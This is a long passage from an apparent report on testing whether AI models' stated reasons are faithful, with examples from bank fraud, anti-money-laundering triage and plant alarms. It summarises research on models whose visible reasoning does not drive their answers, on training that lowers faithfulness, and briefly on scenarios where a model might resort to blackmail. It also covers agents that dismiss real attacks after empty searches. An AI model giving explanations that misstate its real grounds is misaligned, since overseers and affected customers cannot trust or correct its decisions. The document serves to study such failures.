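A checker can change the model's own intermediate work instead of the case. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from a checklist or similar structure, so every edit to that structure has exactly one correct result. In one task, the model grades chemistry answers using a list of six to eight true-or-false items, each worth some points, which determine the grade.

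The model writes the list and the grade, and a program checks whether they agree. The researchers then correct a wrong item or make a right one wrong, give the model the edited list with the same student answer, and ask for the grade again. They count the model as faithful on that case only if its grade matches the list both before and after the edit.

They tested twelve open-weight models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. Averaging the published results over all twelve gives:

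| Task | What the researchers edited | Answer matched before the edit (%) | Matched before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false items | 63 | 46 |
| Checking facts | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70 | 46 |
| Checking statements against a table | A database query | 29 | 22 |
| Predicting a program's output | A variable's value in a step-by-step trace | 46 | 23 |

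Somov and colleagues report an average drop of 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks. That range matches their table only if its largest model, Qwen3-235B, is excluded. With that model included, the drop reaches 24 points for facts and for programs. The drop is small on the table task because the answers so often failed to match to begin with.

Qwen3-235B had the largest drop on programs, from 74% to 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the output from the program itself and don't need the trace. A trace the model doesn't need can be accurate and match the answer without having produced it.

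The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for human oversight, which relies on corrections. An employee who corrects "five payments" to "three" in the model's checklist expects the model to release the card, but the model may keep it blocked.

Stronger instructions to trust the edited list had mixed results. Training on examples of following the edits worked better, raising Qwen3-8B's score on chemistry from 52% to 73%. But on facts, the same training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% and barely changed its score after edits (31% to 29%), so a reviewer can't necessarily steer a more accurate model.

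The gap nearly closed when the model passed its list to a program that applied the rule. In most combinations of model and task, the remaining drop was under three points. Part of this improvement is built into the design, because the model now only has to copy the list. But a bank can use the same design, and should have software apply the rule whenever a written one exists.

These rates come from open models, and the Qwen 3 models ran with their built-in reasoning mode switched off. Stronger systems may behave differently. The standard prompt also didn't mention that anyone might edit the list, so a model that found a list contradicting the student's answer might reasonably have treated the list as a mistake.

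### Editing free-form reasoning

Many models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, but nothing requires the answer to follow from that reasoning. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 items in seven tasks, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each item, they had OpenAI's o3 model write a plausible passage with a subtle flaw that leads to a wrong answer. They placed this passage at the start of the tested model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with a normal run.

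They count a model as faithful on an item only if two conditions hold:

- In both runs, the reasoning, explanation and answer take the same position, or the text identifies why the position changes.
- The planted passage changes the position of the reasoning or the answer.

By this definition, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most failures came from incoherence after the planted passage. In a "silent correction", for example, the model drops the false position and gives a different answer without pointing out the flaw.

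The share of faithful results was 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal decisions. Across models, it ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, its correlation with accuracy was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Training may partly explain the unfaithful results, since adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the share of faithful ones from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues point out that such training rewards the format and the final answer, not whether the reasoning supports that answer.

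Under the second condition, a model that notices the flaw, explains it and returns to its original position counts as unfaithful, because the planted passage didn't change its final position. A bank would want the model to behave this way. Such cases can't account for most of the 49.7%, since incoherence was the more common failure, but their inclusion means the figure isn't a rate of deceptive explanations. The figure also excludes the roughly one quarter of items where the model's original position already agreed with the planted one.

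*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests only whether changing an agent's reasoning changes its answer. Khanzadeh reversed the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o, let the agent continue, and had another model compare the new answer with the original. The two answers were essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of scientific cases and 20% of mathematical cases. In one case, the reversed step denied that humans cause global warming, but the final answer was almost identical to the original.

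Khanzadeh calls this "Reasoning Theater", but he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. The label doesn't fit those cases, because the visible reasoning corrected the planted falsehood. The numbers are doubtful too. He describes 500 queries but bases the overall rate of 76.7% on 30 traces. The three individual rates of 92%, 96% and 20% can't all come from those 30, because they require at least 12, 23 and 5 cases, or 40 in total.

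Mathematics scores comparatively well in Khanzadeh's results and poorly in Han and colleagues', partly because they use different criteria. Khanzadeh counts the reasoning as influential if reversing a step changes the answer to a math problem, while Han and colleagues also require the text to be coherent.

In some systems, the reasoning does drive the decision. When *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a navigation model's written reasoning but left the images and instructions unchanged, the model's score for correct decisions fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. A follow-up test, meant to rule out that the model was merely copying phrases such as "turn right", produced a similar drop.

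A bank that rents a commercial model may be unable to make any of these edits. Han and colleagues left closed models out of their main results because providers often block changes to the reasoning, and the models tended to treat inserted text as a message from the user.

### Unnatural edits and spare reasons

An edit to a model's reasoning may fail to change its decision because the edit doesn't fit the surrounding text. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Inserted sentences that the model hadn't written had almost no effect, and the model often ignored or soon overwrote them. Alternatives that the model generated had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is irrelevant.

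Tests can also make a model seem to rely on its reasoning more than it does. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change a model's behaviour, so a simple count of changed answers greatly overstated how much the model relied on the content. A modest but statistically reliable effect remained when partial reasoning was compared with neutral filler. Changes to the input need a similar control because removing a comma can sometimes change a model's answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. At the bank, the checker could reword the sentence about the payments without changing the number of payments, and see how often that alone changes the decision.

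If the answer stays the same when one stated reason is changed, the model may still have used that reason but had enough others to support the answer. The same problem makes sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about credit factors. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupted single reasoning steps, let models rewrite what followed, and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. In a sample of only ten questions, removing the dispensable steps raised the average importance of the remaining ones from 0.41 to 0.88, on a scale up to 1. Here too, the checker should try removing reasons together, which in a money-laundering alert would mean removing several suspicious transactions at once.

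Measures of faithfulness can be wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked several against an outside criterion that predicted which of two models would be more faithful, and one measure ranked the models in the opposite order. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that existing measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and aren't interchangeable. A checker should record which edit they made and what happened, because "faithful" alone doesn't specify which test the model passed.

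### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues start from what an explanation is for. If it gives the real grounds of a decision, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their test has four steps:

1. A model decides a case and explains the decision.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the decision and a similar new case, and predicts the first model's decision on the new one.
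3. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
4. The first model decides the new case, and the researchers compare.

They express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. To avoid unnatural inputs, the new cases were taken from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Each new case differed from the original in at most two features.

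Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. This is the best evidence that such explanations contain information about how a model decides. It doesn't prove that the stated reasons drove the decision, because another model's explanation helped nearly as much. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in every family they tested. They take this difference as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own workings, but most of the gain doesn't require such knowledge.

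Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas like the one with the car. Some of the shortfall is because models are inconsistent, and even a perfect predictor couldn't have scored above 77.8% for one of them. In the income task, changes of education or occupation were more likely than other changes to come with a misleading explanation. Changes of sex, race or age were not, which is reassuring, but only for that task. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not be enough where every case has to be safe. Explanations could predict decisions well for most of the bank's customers without showing that a few postcodes affected the outcome.

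A checker can also test a single explanation. If the model writes that it would have released the card had the device been older, the checker can increase the device's age and see whether the model releases the card. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their self-descriptions match their behaviour in this way.

### Does the cause matter if the block was justified?

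Suppose the bank has confirmed the five payments and the new device, and its rule requires a block. On one view, no further check is needed. Anyone applying the rule would have blocked the card, so the customer has no complaint about the outcome, however the model reached it. The explanation works like a lawyer's argument, which a judge can assess without knowing why the lawyer believes it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people who make decisions with a model's help treat its explanations as arguments of this kind. This approach is also practical, because recounting payments gives a definite answer, while tests of faithfulness often give conflicting results.

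The opposing view is that an unstated reason does harm that no check of a single case can detect. Suppose 100 customers meet the rule's conditions and the model blocks only the 40 who live in certain postcodes. All 40 blocks rest on true facts and a sound rule. Only the records of the other 60 customers would reveal the discrimination, and nobody has a reason to open them because those customers' cards still work. The stated reason also misleads anyone who relies on it in later cases, such as a customer who keeps her old phone to avoid another block. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this too, writing that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

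When a rule requires a block, an independent justification is enough to decide whether the block should stand. If the rule permits a block but doesn't require it, the same facts show only that the model was allowed to block the customer, and she still doesn't know why it did. For credit refusals in the United States, an independent justification is not enough, because the law requires the notice to give the factors the lender actually considered.

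The bank can avoid much of the dispute by letting its rule engine decide and using the language model only to put the result into words. If the model decides, the bank needs to compare the blocked customers with those who met the same conditions but kept their cards, which is the same kind of comparison the auditor of a credit model needs.

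## Fraud engines: from a reason code to the transactions behind it

A fraud engine usually produces a reason in six steps:

1. It receives an event, such as a request to make a payment.
2. It computes *features* from this event and earlier ones, for example the number of payments in the past week.
3. Rules test some of the features, and a model combines many of them into a score.
4. A fired rule or a high score leads to a decision, which may be to send the case to an analyst.
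5. A lookup table converts the rule, or the features that raised the score, into reason codes.
6. A person or a language model writes a note for the analyst.

The stated reason can stop matching the data at any of these steps, and the person writing the note may see only the codes. A checker therefore has to trace the note back to the payments.

### Late payments and changing features

Late events lower a count, unlike the duplicated events that inflated it in the blocked card example. A card payment made on a plane may reach the bank only after the plane lands, and an engine that decides before then counts one payment too few.

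A system can also turn missing data into a definite value. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. The bank's model uses 280 features, most of them counts, sums and ratios over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. The system enters zero for any missing numeric value, on the grounds that no transaction record means no activity. That is true only if the records are complete, so a busy account can look idle if a payment feed fails.

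Zero is a worse substitute for missing values in features that aren't counts. One of OCBC's features is how recently the police issued an order concerning the customer. If the bank stores this as the number of days since the last order and fills the gaps with zero, a customer who has never had an order looks the same as one whose order was issued today, unless the bank codes that feature separately.

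Recomputing a feature later can bring in payments made after the engine's decision. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) computed features from a month of simulated mobile-money transfers. One feature was how often each account appears in the entire dataset, so the count for a transfer on the first day includes transfers from the following four weeks. Sharma acknowledges that the results for these features assume the complete network is available. A checker who recomputes a feature has to leave out events after the decision, as in the case of the blocked card.

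If the bank stores each feature's value with the decision, the checker can compare three numbers. For a count of payments in the past seven days, the possibilities include:

| Stored with the decision | Recount of events recorded by then | Recount of all events known today | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | The records agree |
| 12 | 12 | 14 | Two payments arrived late; the count had factual support, but the data were incomplete |
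| 12 | 9 | 9 | The engine counted duplicates or used an outdated value |
| Nothing | 9 | 14 | Nobody can tell which count the engine used |

### Reasons for the score and reasons for the decision

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the fraud engine of a large online merchant. Its model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The engine approves payments below 500 (82.1% of the total), rejects those above 617 (3.2%) and sends the ones in between to analysts. The merchant's rules also send analysts some payments outside that band, which make up 6.2% of the data.

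Suppose one of those rules picks out a payment with a score of 300, and the engine lists the features that contributed most to the score. The list may explain the score accurately, but the analyst is reviewing the payment because of the rule. The record therefore has to store what sent the payment to the analyst.

A feature can also drive the score because of a quirk in the data. In Sharma's simulated transfers, the change in the sender's balance was within one currency unit of the amount sent for 99.45% of the frauds, but for only 21.3% of the legitimate transfers. Sharma attributes this pattern to the simulator, not to anything fraudsters do. With the sender's balances included, the model reached an average precision of 0.998 out of 1. Deleting the feature that measured the mismatch wasn't enough, because the model could rebuild it from the balances and the amount, so Sharma removed the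 sender's balances too. If they had stayed, a reason such as "balance matches transfer" would have been true of the transaction and faithful to the model, but useless for finding real fraud.

### Three payments, "too many"

In another invented case, a customer rarely uses her second bank account. In the week she moves house, she uses it to pay a solicitor and a removal firm, then tries to pay her new landlord. The bank holds this third payment. Its model starts at log odds of −2.2, adds a contribution for each feature, and holds any payment with a total above zero.

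| Feature | Value | Contribution | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in the past 7 days | 3 | −0.2 | Recent payments |
| Weekly payments compared with the 180-day average | 12.9 times | +1.6 | Recent payments |
| Earlier payments to this payee | 0 | +1.0 | Payee |
| Age of the payee's account | 20 days | +0.3 | Payee |

The total is 0.5, so the bank holds the payment. It adds up the feature contributions in each group and reports a code for the group, not for each feature. Recent payments contribute 1.4 and the payee 1.3, so the record reads "too many recent payments; unfamiliar payee".

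The second code has factual support, because she had never paid this landlord. The first code doesn't, because the log lists three payments in one week and the bank's typical customer makes nine. Her count was so ordinary that it slightly lowered the score. The comparison with her own past raised it. The account had six payments in 180 days, or about 0.23 a week, and three in one week is 12.9 times that rate.

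A counterfactual test could easily miss this. If the checker deletes the two earlier payments and recomputes the features, the count falls to one and the ratio to 6.4. If the contributions of these two features then fall to −0.3 and +0.9, the total is −0.3 and the payment goes through. The code seems faithful because recent payments affected the decision, but they mattered only because the account had been quiet for months. An accurate code would be "more payments than usual for this account".

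An employee who reads "too many recent payments" and finds three in the log may report a broken counter, even though the counter is right and the error is in the code table. The bank could give each of the two features its own code, or print the values and the comparison beside the code.

Adding up the contributions in each group also favours groups with many features. In OCBC's model, 263 of the 280 features describe transaction patterns and 15 describe the customer's account and background, with some overlap between groups. If a bank had one code for each group, many small contributions could make the transaction code rank first even when a single fact about the customer mattered more than any of them. OCBC avoids this by passing individual features to the next step.

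### Notes written from codes

For each alert, OCBC takes the ten features with the largest Shapley attributions in either direction. It gives the score and each feature's name, value and contribution to a language model, which writes the analyst's note in a fixed JSON format. OCBC instructs the model to cite only those features and not to speculate.

In the house-move case, this information would show that the count was three and had lowered the score. A model given only the code would probably write something like "The customer made an unusually high number of payments this week." Because the note agrees with the code, the analyst might take it as confirmation.

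OCBC's arrangement is safer, but its language model still receives features rather than transactions, so it can't detect a wrong feature. Zhang and colleagues at OCBC list prompt instructions and periodic expert ratings as the safeguards for the notes. In live use, analysts confirmed mule accounts in 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier rules, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. These results are good evidence for the scoring model but provide little evidence about the notes, because an alert counts as confirmed if the account belongs to a mule, even if every reason in the note is wrong.

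A language model that can look up the data doesn't necessarily do better. Sharma gave one access to the transaction, the classifier's score with its main attributions, the surrounding network of accounts, and labelled reference cases. On a balanced sample of cases with intermediate scores, its verdicts were correct 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a threshold on the classifier's score. When the model disagreed with the threshold, it was usually wrong, and it gave a coherent rationale every time. An analyst reading those rationales couldn't have used their quality to tell which verdicts were correct. The data are simulated, so the size of the accuracy gap may not carry over to a real bank.

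An agent may also reach a verdict without finding anything. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that agents triaging security alerts tended to dismiss real attacks when they retrieved no records. For each of five existing approaches, between 97 and 208 of the 225 investigations of real attacks included at least one search that returned nothing. A note that reads "no suspicious activity found" therefore needs a record of the searches behind it.

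### A money-laundering system with a citation verifier

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a system that recommends whether to dismiss a money-laundering alert, monitor the customer, or escalate the case for investigation. The system gives a language model identified pieces of evidence and checks what the model writes about them.

Software first assembles an *evidence bundle* containing whatever triggered the alert, the transactions, the customer's profile, the relevant policies and descriptions of laundering methods, and similar past cases. It filters the available material by customer, period, type of alert and access rights, then ranks what remains by relevance. It drops near-duplicates and prioritizes the latest version of each policy. Every item in the bundle has a fixed identifier.

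The model may cite only these identifiers. It must cite at least one in every paragraph and separate supporting evidence from contradictory or missing evidence. A verifier then checks that every cited item is in the bundle and that the amounts, dates, order of events and comparisons with thresholds agree with the evidence. If a check fails, the verifier returns a specific message, such as that a total conflicts with a particular item, and the model rewrites the text. The paragraph rule is loose, since a paragraph with four claims and one citation satisfies it.

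The system then runs two kinds of counterfactual check. In one, it makes small, plausible edits to the case based on the reasons the model gave, such as removing a high-risk counterparty or narrowing the time window. In the other, it removes an important piece of evidence and runs the model again. The model should stop citing the missing item and adjust its reasoning or its decision. If its output doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on the evidence it cited.

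The edits start from the reasons in the model's explanation, so the test misses any factor left out of it. An audit based on the model's own report would miss the customer's postcode in the same way. A separate validator, which can be a set of rules or a small scoring model, determines whether an edit counts as flipping the decision, so the flip rate partly reflects how the validator behaves.

Torres and colleagues compared three versions of the system, and each measure in their results counts something different:

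| Measure | Share of what | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity: the cited item is in the bundle | Citations | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support: the cited item contains the names and numbers in the sentence | Sentences | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness under removal: the model responds properly when it loses a key item | Reruns | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
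| Flip rate: the system finds a small edit that changes the validator's result | Alerts | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The two rates have different denominators, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.88 doesn't mean that 10% of citations are real but unhelpful. A bank would want to know the share of notes that are sound, and multiplying the rates doesn't give that either. As a rough guide, if a note had five sentences and errors were independent, every sentence would be supported in about 53% of notes (0.88⁵). Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make the true share higher.

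The paper also compares the system with conventional methods by their F1 scores for escalations. F1 combines *precision* (the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious) with *recall* (the share of suspicious alerts that the method escalated). Simple rules scored 0.29, boosted decision trees 0.51 and a model of the transaction network 0.56. The language model scored 0.41 alone, 0.59 with retrieval and 0.62 in the full system. The full system's precision was 0.53, so nearly half of its escalations were wrong, although the cited evidence supported 88% of the sentences it wrote.

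### How far the triage results can be trusted

The large jump in citation validity from adding retrieval is hard to interpret. Citation validity measures whether a cited item is in the retrieved bundle, but the model alone had no retrieved bundle. According to the paper, the verifier ran on every version that used a language model and rejected citations to items that don't exist, so citation validity should have been 1.00 throughout. The paper doesn't explain why it wasn't. Perhaps the system released some notes that still failed after several repairs, or perhaps the researchers scored the notes before repair.

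Evidence support tests whether the details in a sentence match those in the item it cites. The sentence "the customer sent 9,000 to account X" passes if the cited item contains both 9,000 and account X, even if the customer received the money. An entailment check would catch this error because it tests whether the item implies the whole sentence.

The removal test has a similar weakness. It partly measures whether the model stops citing the missing item, but the verifier already rejects citations to items outside the bundle. The rest depends on whether the reasoning or the decision moves "in the expected direction", and the paper doesn't specify who decides what to expect. A model with plenty of other evidence may be right not to change its decision. The paper cites Section 4.7 for the protocol, but Section 4 ends at 4.6. An earlier section describes the method in general terms but omits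 the size of the permitted edits and the threshold for a flip. The paper also defines a useful control, in which irrelevant changes should not change the decision, but reports no result for it.

The most informative comparison is between the two versions with retrieval, where faithfulness under removal rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Even this isn't an independent test, because the full system's own checks include removing evidence. The paper doesn't describe any step in which a failed counterfactual check changes the recommendation, so it's unclear how those checks also improved the escalations.

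Torres and colleagues don't name the models. They mention one large model and one smaller model "or an open-source instruct model", and don't specify which of them produced the figures in the results, or on which dataset.

The main dataset is SynthAML, which Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues generated from the records of the Danish bank Spar Nord and described in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (2023). (Torres and colleagues call it "SynthAML10", apparently because a reference number follows the name in the original article.) It has 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, but very few fields. Each alert has an identifier, a date and an outcome. Each transaction has a time, a direction, one of four types, and a size on a standardised logarithmic scale, so a payment appears as a number such as 2.66 rather than an amount in kroner. To protect the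 bank's customers, Jensen and colleagues also replaced each alert's date with a random one from the same quarter.

SynthAML has no counterparties, customer profiles or policies. Torres and colleagues wrote the policy documents themselves. They also say they built summaries of past SynthAML cases from fields such as "top counterparties", which the dataset doesn't contain. Their second source, a simulator called AMLSim, generates networks of accounts, so some of the evidence may have come from it.

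The accuracy figures from Torres and colleagues also fit SynthAML poorly. About 17% of SynthAML's alerts ended in a report to the authorities. At that rate, their boosted trees' precision of 0.42 and recall of 0.66 would normally mean that a reported alert gets a higher score than a dismissed one at least 74% of the time. For Jensen and colleagues' boosted trees, the figure was 64% on SynthAML's synthetic data. Different features or a different dataset could explain the gap.

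A bank could still adopt the design's fixed identifiers, bounded set of evidence and rerun without the key item. But the rates can't be used to predict how often a real bank's notes would be right.

### What fraud analysts do with the reasons

Analysts might catch a false reason before it does harm. Amarasinghe and colleagues studied three professional fraud analysts reviewing the merchant's real past payments, with 500 payments for each kind of display. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally a list of the six features that mattered most to the score. Three established methods produced such lists. Two other lists were placebos, one showing random features and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address.

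| Display | Mean time (seconds) | Revenue lost to wrong decisions (%) | Frauds caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 9.5 | 48.6 |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 8.9 | 49.3 |
| With TreeSHAP list | 67.3 | 9.7 | 38.4 |
| With TreeInterpreter list | 65.6 | 10.0 | 40.5 |
| With LIME list | 57.7 | 11.6 | 38.7 |
| With random list | 56.3 | 9.0 | 38.7 |
| With irrelevant list | 62.2 | 9.7 | 29.9 |

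The score made the analysts faster, mostly because they passed fewer cases to a senior colleague. The researchers added ten minutes for each case passed on. The lists of reasons slowed the analysts down again without improving their decisions, and placebo lists, which were random or irrelevant, did about as well as lists from the real methods. The analysts still rated the quality of information much lower with the placebo lists, and said they were surer of their decisions with the real ones.

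The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, which leaves roughly 75 frauds per display. The share of frauds caught fell from 49% to around 39%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant but would matter if real. The displays also came in a fixed order, so by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore the lists.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts had a different result. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. Half of the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, and the analysts couldn't escalate cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate, allowed escalation and measured errors in money.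 Their set-up is closer to the analysts' real work, so their result deserves more weight, though it covers only three analysts at one merchant.

Both studies cast doubt on analysts' opinions as a test of reasons. OCBC's analysts said the written notes took less effort than charts of attributions, which may be true, but the merchant's analysts also felt better informed with explanations that didn't help them. Agreement with analysts isn't a test of faithfulness either, because a list can match an analyst's views perfectly and still misdescribe the model. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), set in the same fraud task, found that LIME's lists were the worst match of three methods for the features analysts considered important, possibly because LIME kept naming the same feature.

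Neither experiment tested whether analysts would notice a false statement about a payment. The random lists were unfaithful because they gave real features made-up importance, but they contained no statement, such as "five payments", that analysts could have found to be false by checking the log. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context with the features, including whether the features reflected accurate information.

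### Evidence missing from live operation

Research on language models in fraud work has mostly measured accuracy on stored cases. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 49 sources, 18 of them on fraud and investigations. None of the 18 reported the time per decision, the monetary cost per decision, or *calibration*, which is whether cases given an 80% probability turn out to be fraud 80% of the time. One reported the running time for a batch, one reported the amount of text processed, and three reported some evidence involving reviewers or users. In a typical result, the scam detector in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) made fewer false accusations once it could retrieve known scams and company policies. This result is about the detector's verdicts and doesn't show whether its explanations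 were true.

Time and cost affect how many reasons a bank can check. In Torres and colleagues' system, every repair and counterfactual rerun requires another call to the language model. They suggest saving the full procedure for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. That is sensible for finding criminals, but it would leave the reasons unchecked for alerts that the system confidently dismisses, which are the ones an analyst is least likely to open.

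Gabani worked alone, did not conduct a systematic review, and stopped adding sources to the count in May 2026. Few of the sources cover card fraud at banks, and the last round of searching targeted live moderation systems but not the speed or cost of fraud systems, so some of the gap may come from the search. A further search in July found newer papers with calibration figures and, in one case, a time limit for preparing documents in payment disputes. OCBC's live results also appeared after the count closed. Banks may have more evidence than they publish, because details of a working fraud system help fraudsters.

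Gabani's deployment checklist includes a minimum standard for explanations: retrieved evidence should support each rationale, and tests should be able to detect fabricated ones. Gabani also proposes an experiment to measure how many fabricated or unsupported rationales auditors catch when they inspect free text, text based on feature attributions, and explanations built from the output of software tools.

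## Alarm management: from a justified alarm to the state of the plant

An industrial alarm usually has a much shorter stated reason than a fraud alert, often just a reading and a limit, such as "tank level 85%, limit 80%". A checker can easily confirm that the stored reading exceeds the stored limit. It is harder to find out whether the tank is really that full, because the instrument that takes the reading can stick, drift or break. Data validity therefore matters more here than in any of the earlier examples.

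### Two justifications for one alarm

ANSI/ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for alarm systems in the process industries, has plants justify each alarm before they put it into service. Engineers call this step *rationalization*. For a storage tank, the entry in the alarm database might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Inlet valve open too far, or outlet blocked |
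| Consequence | The tank overflows about 50 minutes after the alarm |
| Operator action | Close the inlet valve |
| Setpoint | 80% full |

If the team can't name anything for the operator to do, the event shouldn't be an alarm at all.

This entry justifies having the alarm, but a particular activation is justified only if the reading is also true at that moment. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 85% while the tank is half empty. The reading exceeds the setpoint, so the alarm sounds, and the operator follows the documented instruction and closes the inlet even though the tank needs filling. An auditor who reads the alarm database will find nothing wrong with it.

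### Threshold, hysteresis and delay

The liquid in a tank moves, so its measured level jitters. Suppose the sensor gives one reading a minute, starting at minute 0:

79.6, 80.1, 79.8, 80.3, 79.9, 80.4, 80.8, 81.1, 80.6, 79.7, 79.0, 77.8

An alarm that only compares each reading with 80% sounds three times in five minutes. Engineers prevent these repeated alarms with *hysteresis*, a gap between the level that starts the alarm and the level that clears it. In the simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a high alarm with threshold *L* and hysteresis *h* starts when the reading reaches *L* and clears only when it falls below *L* − *h*. A delay can also require the reading to stay at or above the threshold for some time before the alarm sounds.

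| Rule for the tank | Sounds at minute | Clears at minute |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 80% | 1, 3 and 5 | 2, 4 and 9 |
| With hysteresis of 2 points | 1 | 11 |
| With hysteresis and a 2-minute delay | 7 | 11 |

The delay matters little here because the operator has 50 minutes to respond. If the operator had only three minutes, the delay would use up most of that time.

These settings complicate the test for rule sufficiency. At minute 10 the alarm is still active although the reading is 79.0%. A checker who compares only that reading with the threshold would mark the reason "level above 80%" as contradicted, and might report a fault even though the alarm is following its rule. The checker also needs the earlier readings and the hysteresis and delay settings in force at the time.

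Neither setting helps against a stuck sensor. A reading frozen at 85% outlasts any delay and never falls far enough to clear the alarm.

### A stuck sensor in a filling tank

A sensor that sticks below the setpoint is more dangerous, because then no alarm sounds. Suppose the tank holds 50 cubic metres and is 60% full at 14:00, when the sensor sticks at 60%. The flow meters show 20 cubic metres an hour coming in and 8 going out. The volume after *t* hours should be

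*V* = *V*₀ + (*F*in − *F*out) × *t*,

where *V*₀ is the starting volume and the two *F*s are the flows. By 14:30, that gives 30 + 12 × 0.5 = 36 cubic metres, or 72%.

| Check at 14:30 | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Is 60% between 0% and 100%? | Pass |
| Rate of change | Did the reading move by more than 2 points in a minute? | Pass |
| Second sensor | 60% against 72% | Fail |
| Balance of flows | 60% against 72% | Fail |

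The range check would catch a broken sensor that reads −5%, and the rate check would catch a sudden jump, but a plausible frozen value passes both. A test for unusual stillness might help, although a calm tank with equal inflow and outflow also gives a flat reading. The second sensor helps only if it fails independently, because two sensors that measure through the same blocked pipe can both give the same wrong level.

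To use the balance, the plant has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. If each flow meter is accurate to within 2%, their combined error is at most 0.56 cubic metres an hour, or about 0.6 points of level by 14:30, which is far smaller than a gap of 12 points. With a tolerance of 3 points, the software would report a problem after seven and a half minutes, well before the true level reaches the alarm setpoint at 14:50 and the tank overflows at 15:40. But the meter errors build up and could account for 27 points after a day, so the calculation has to restart regularly from a level that somebody has confirmed.

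The balance shows that the measurements conflict, but it doesn't identify which one is wrong. If the tank were leaking 12 cubic metres an hour, the level would stay at 60% and the sensor's reading would be correct. Until somebody takes another measurement, such as the pressure at the bottom of the tank, the claim "level 60%" is undetermined.

### When the controller acts on a false reading

A false reading can also change the process being measured. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The normal pressure is 3.0 bar, so the controller receives a reading of 1.8 bar and closes the vent to raise the pressure. If it brought the reading back to the normal 3.0 bar, the true pressure would be 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the protective system cuts the heating.

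Vyas and Mercangöz look for such faults with a statistical model of 42 signals from normal operation. One of its statistics measures how far the signals depart from their usual relationships with each other. In a test of the biased sensor, it revealed the problem within a minute. A second statistic, which measures unusually large variation within the normal relationships, responded much later, after the controller had acted on the false pressure.

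Detecting a fault is easier than identifying it. For example, a biased pressure sensor and a partly blocked vent look alike at first. Across 20 scenarios, some with several faults at once, a rule-based diagnosis ranked a real fault first in 14, and GPT-5 mini did so in 18.

The simulation also differs from a real plant in that its protective system acts on the true pressure, so the false reading can't disable it. A real protective system has to rely on its own sensors, which need the same checks.

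### The light at Three Mile Island

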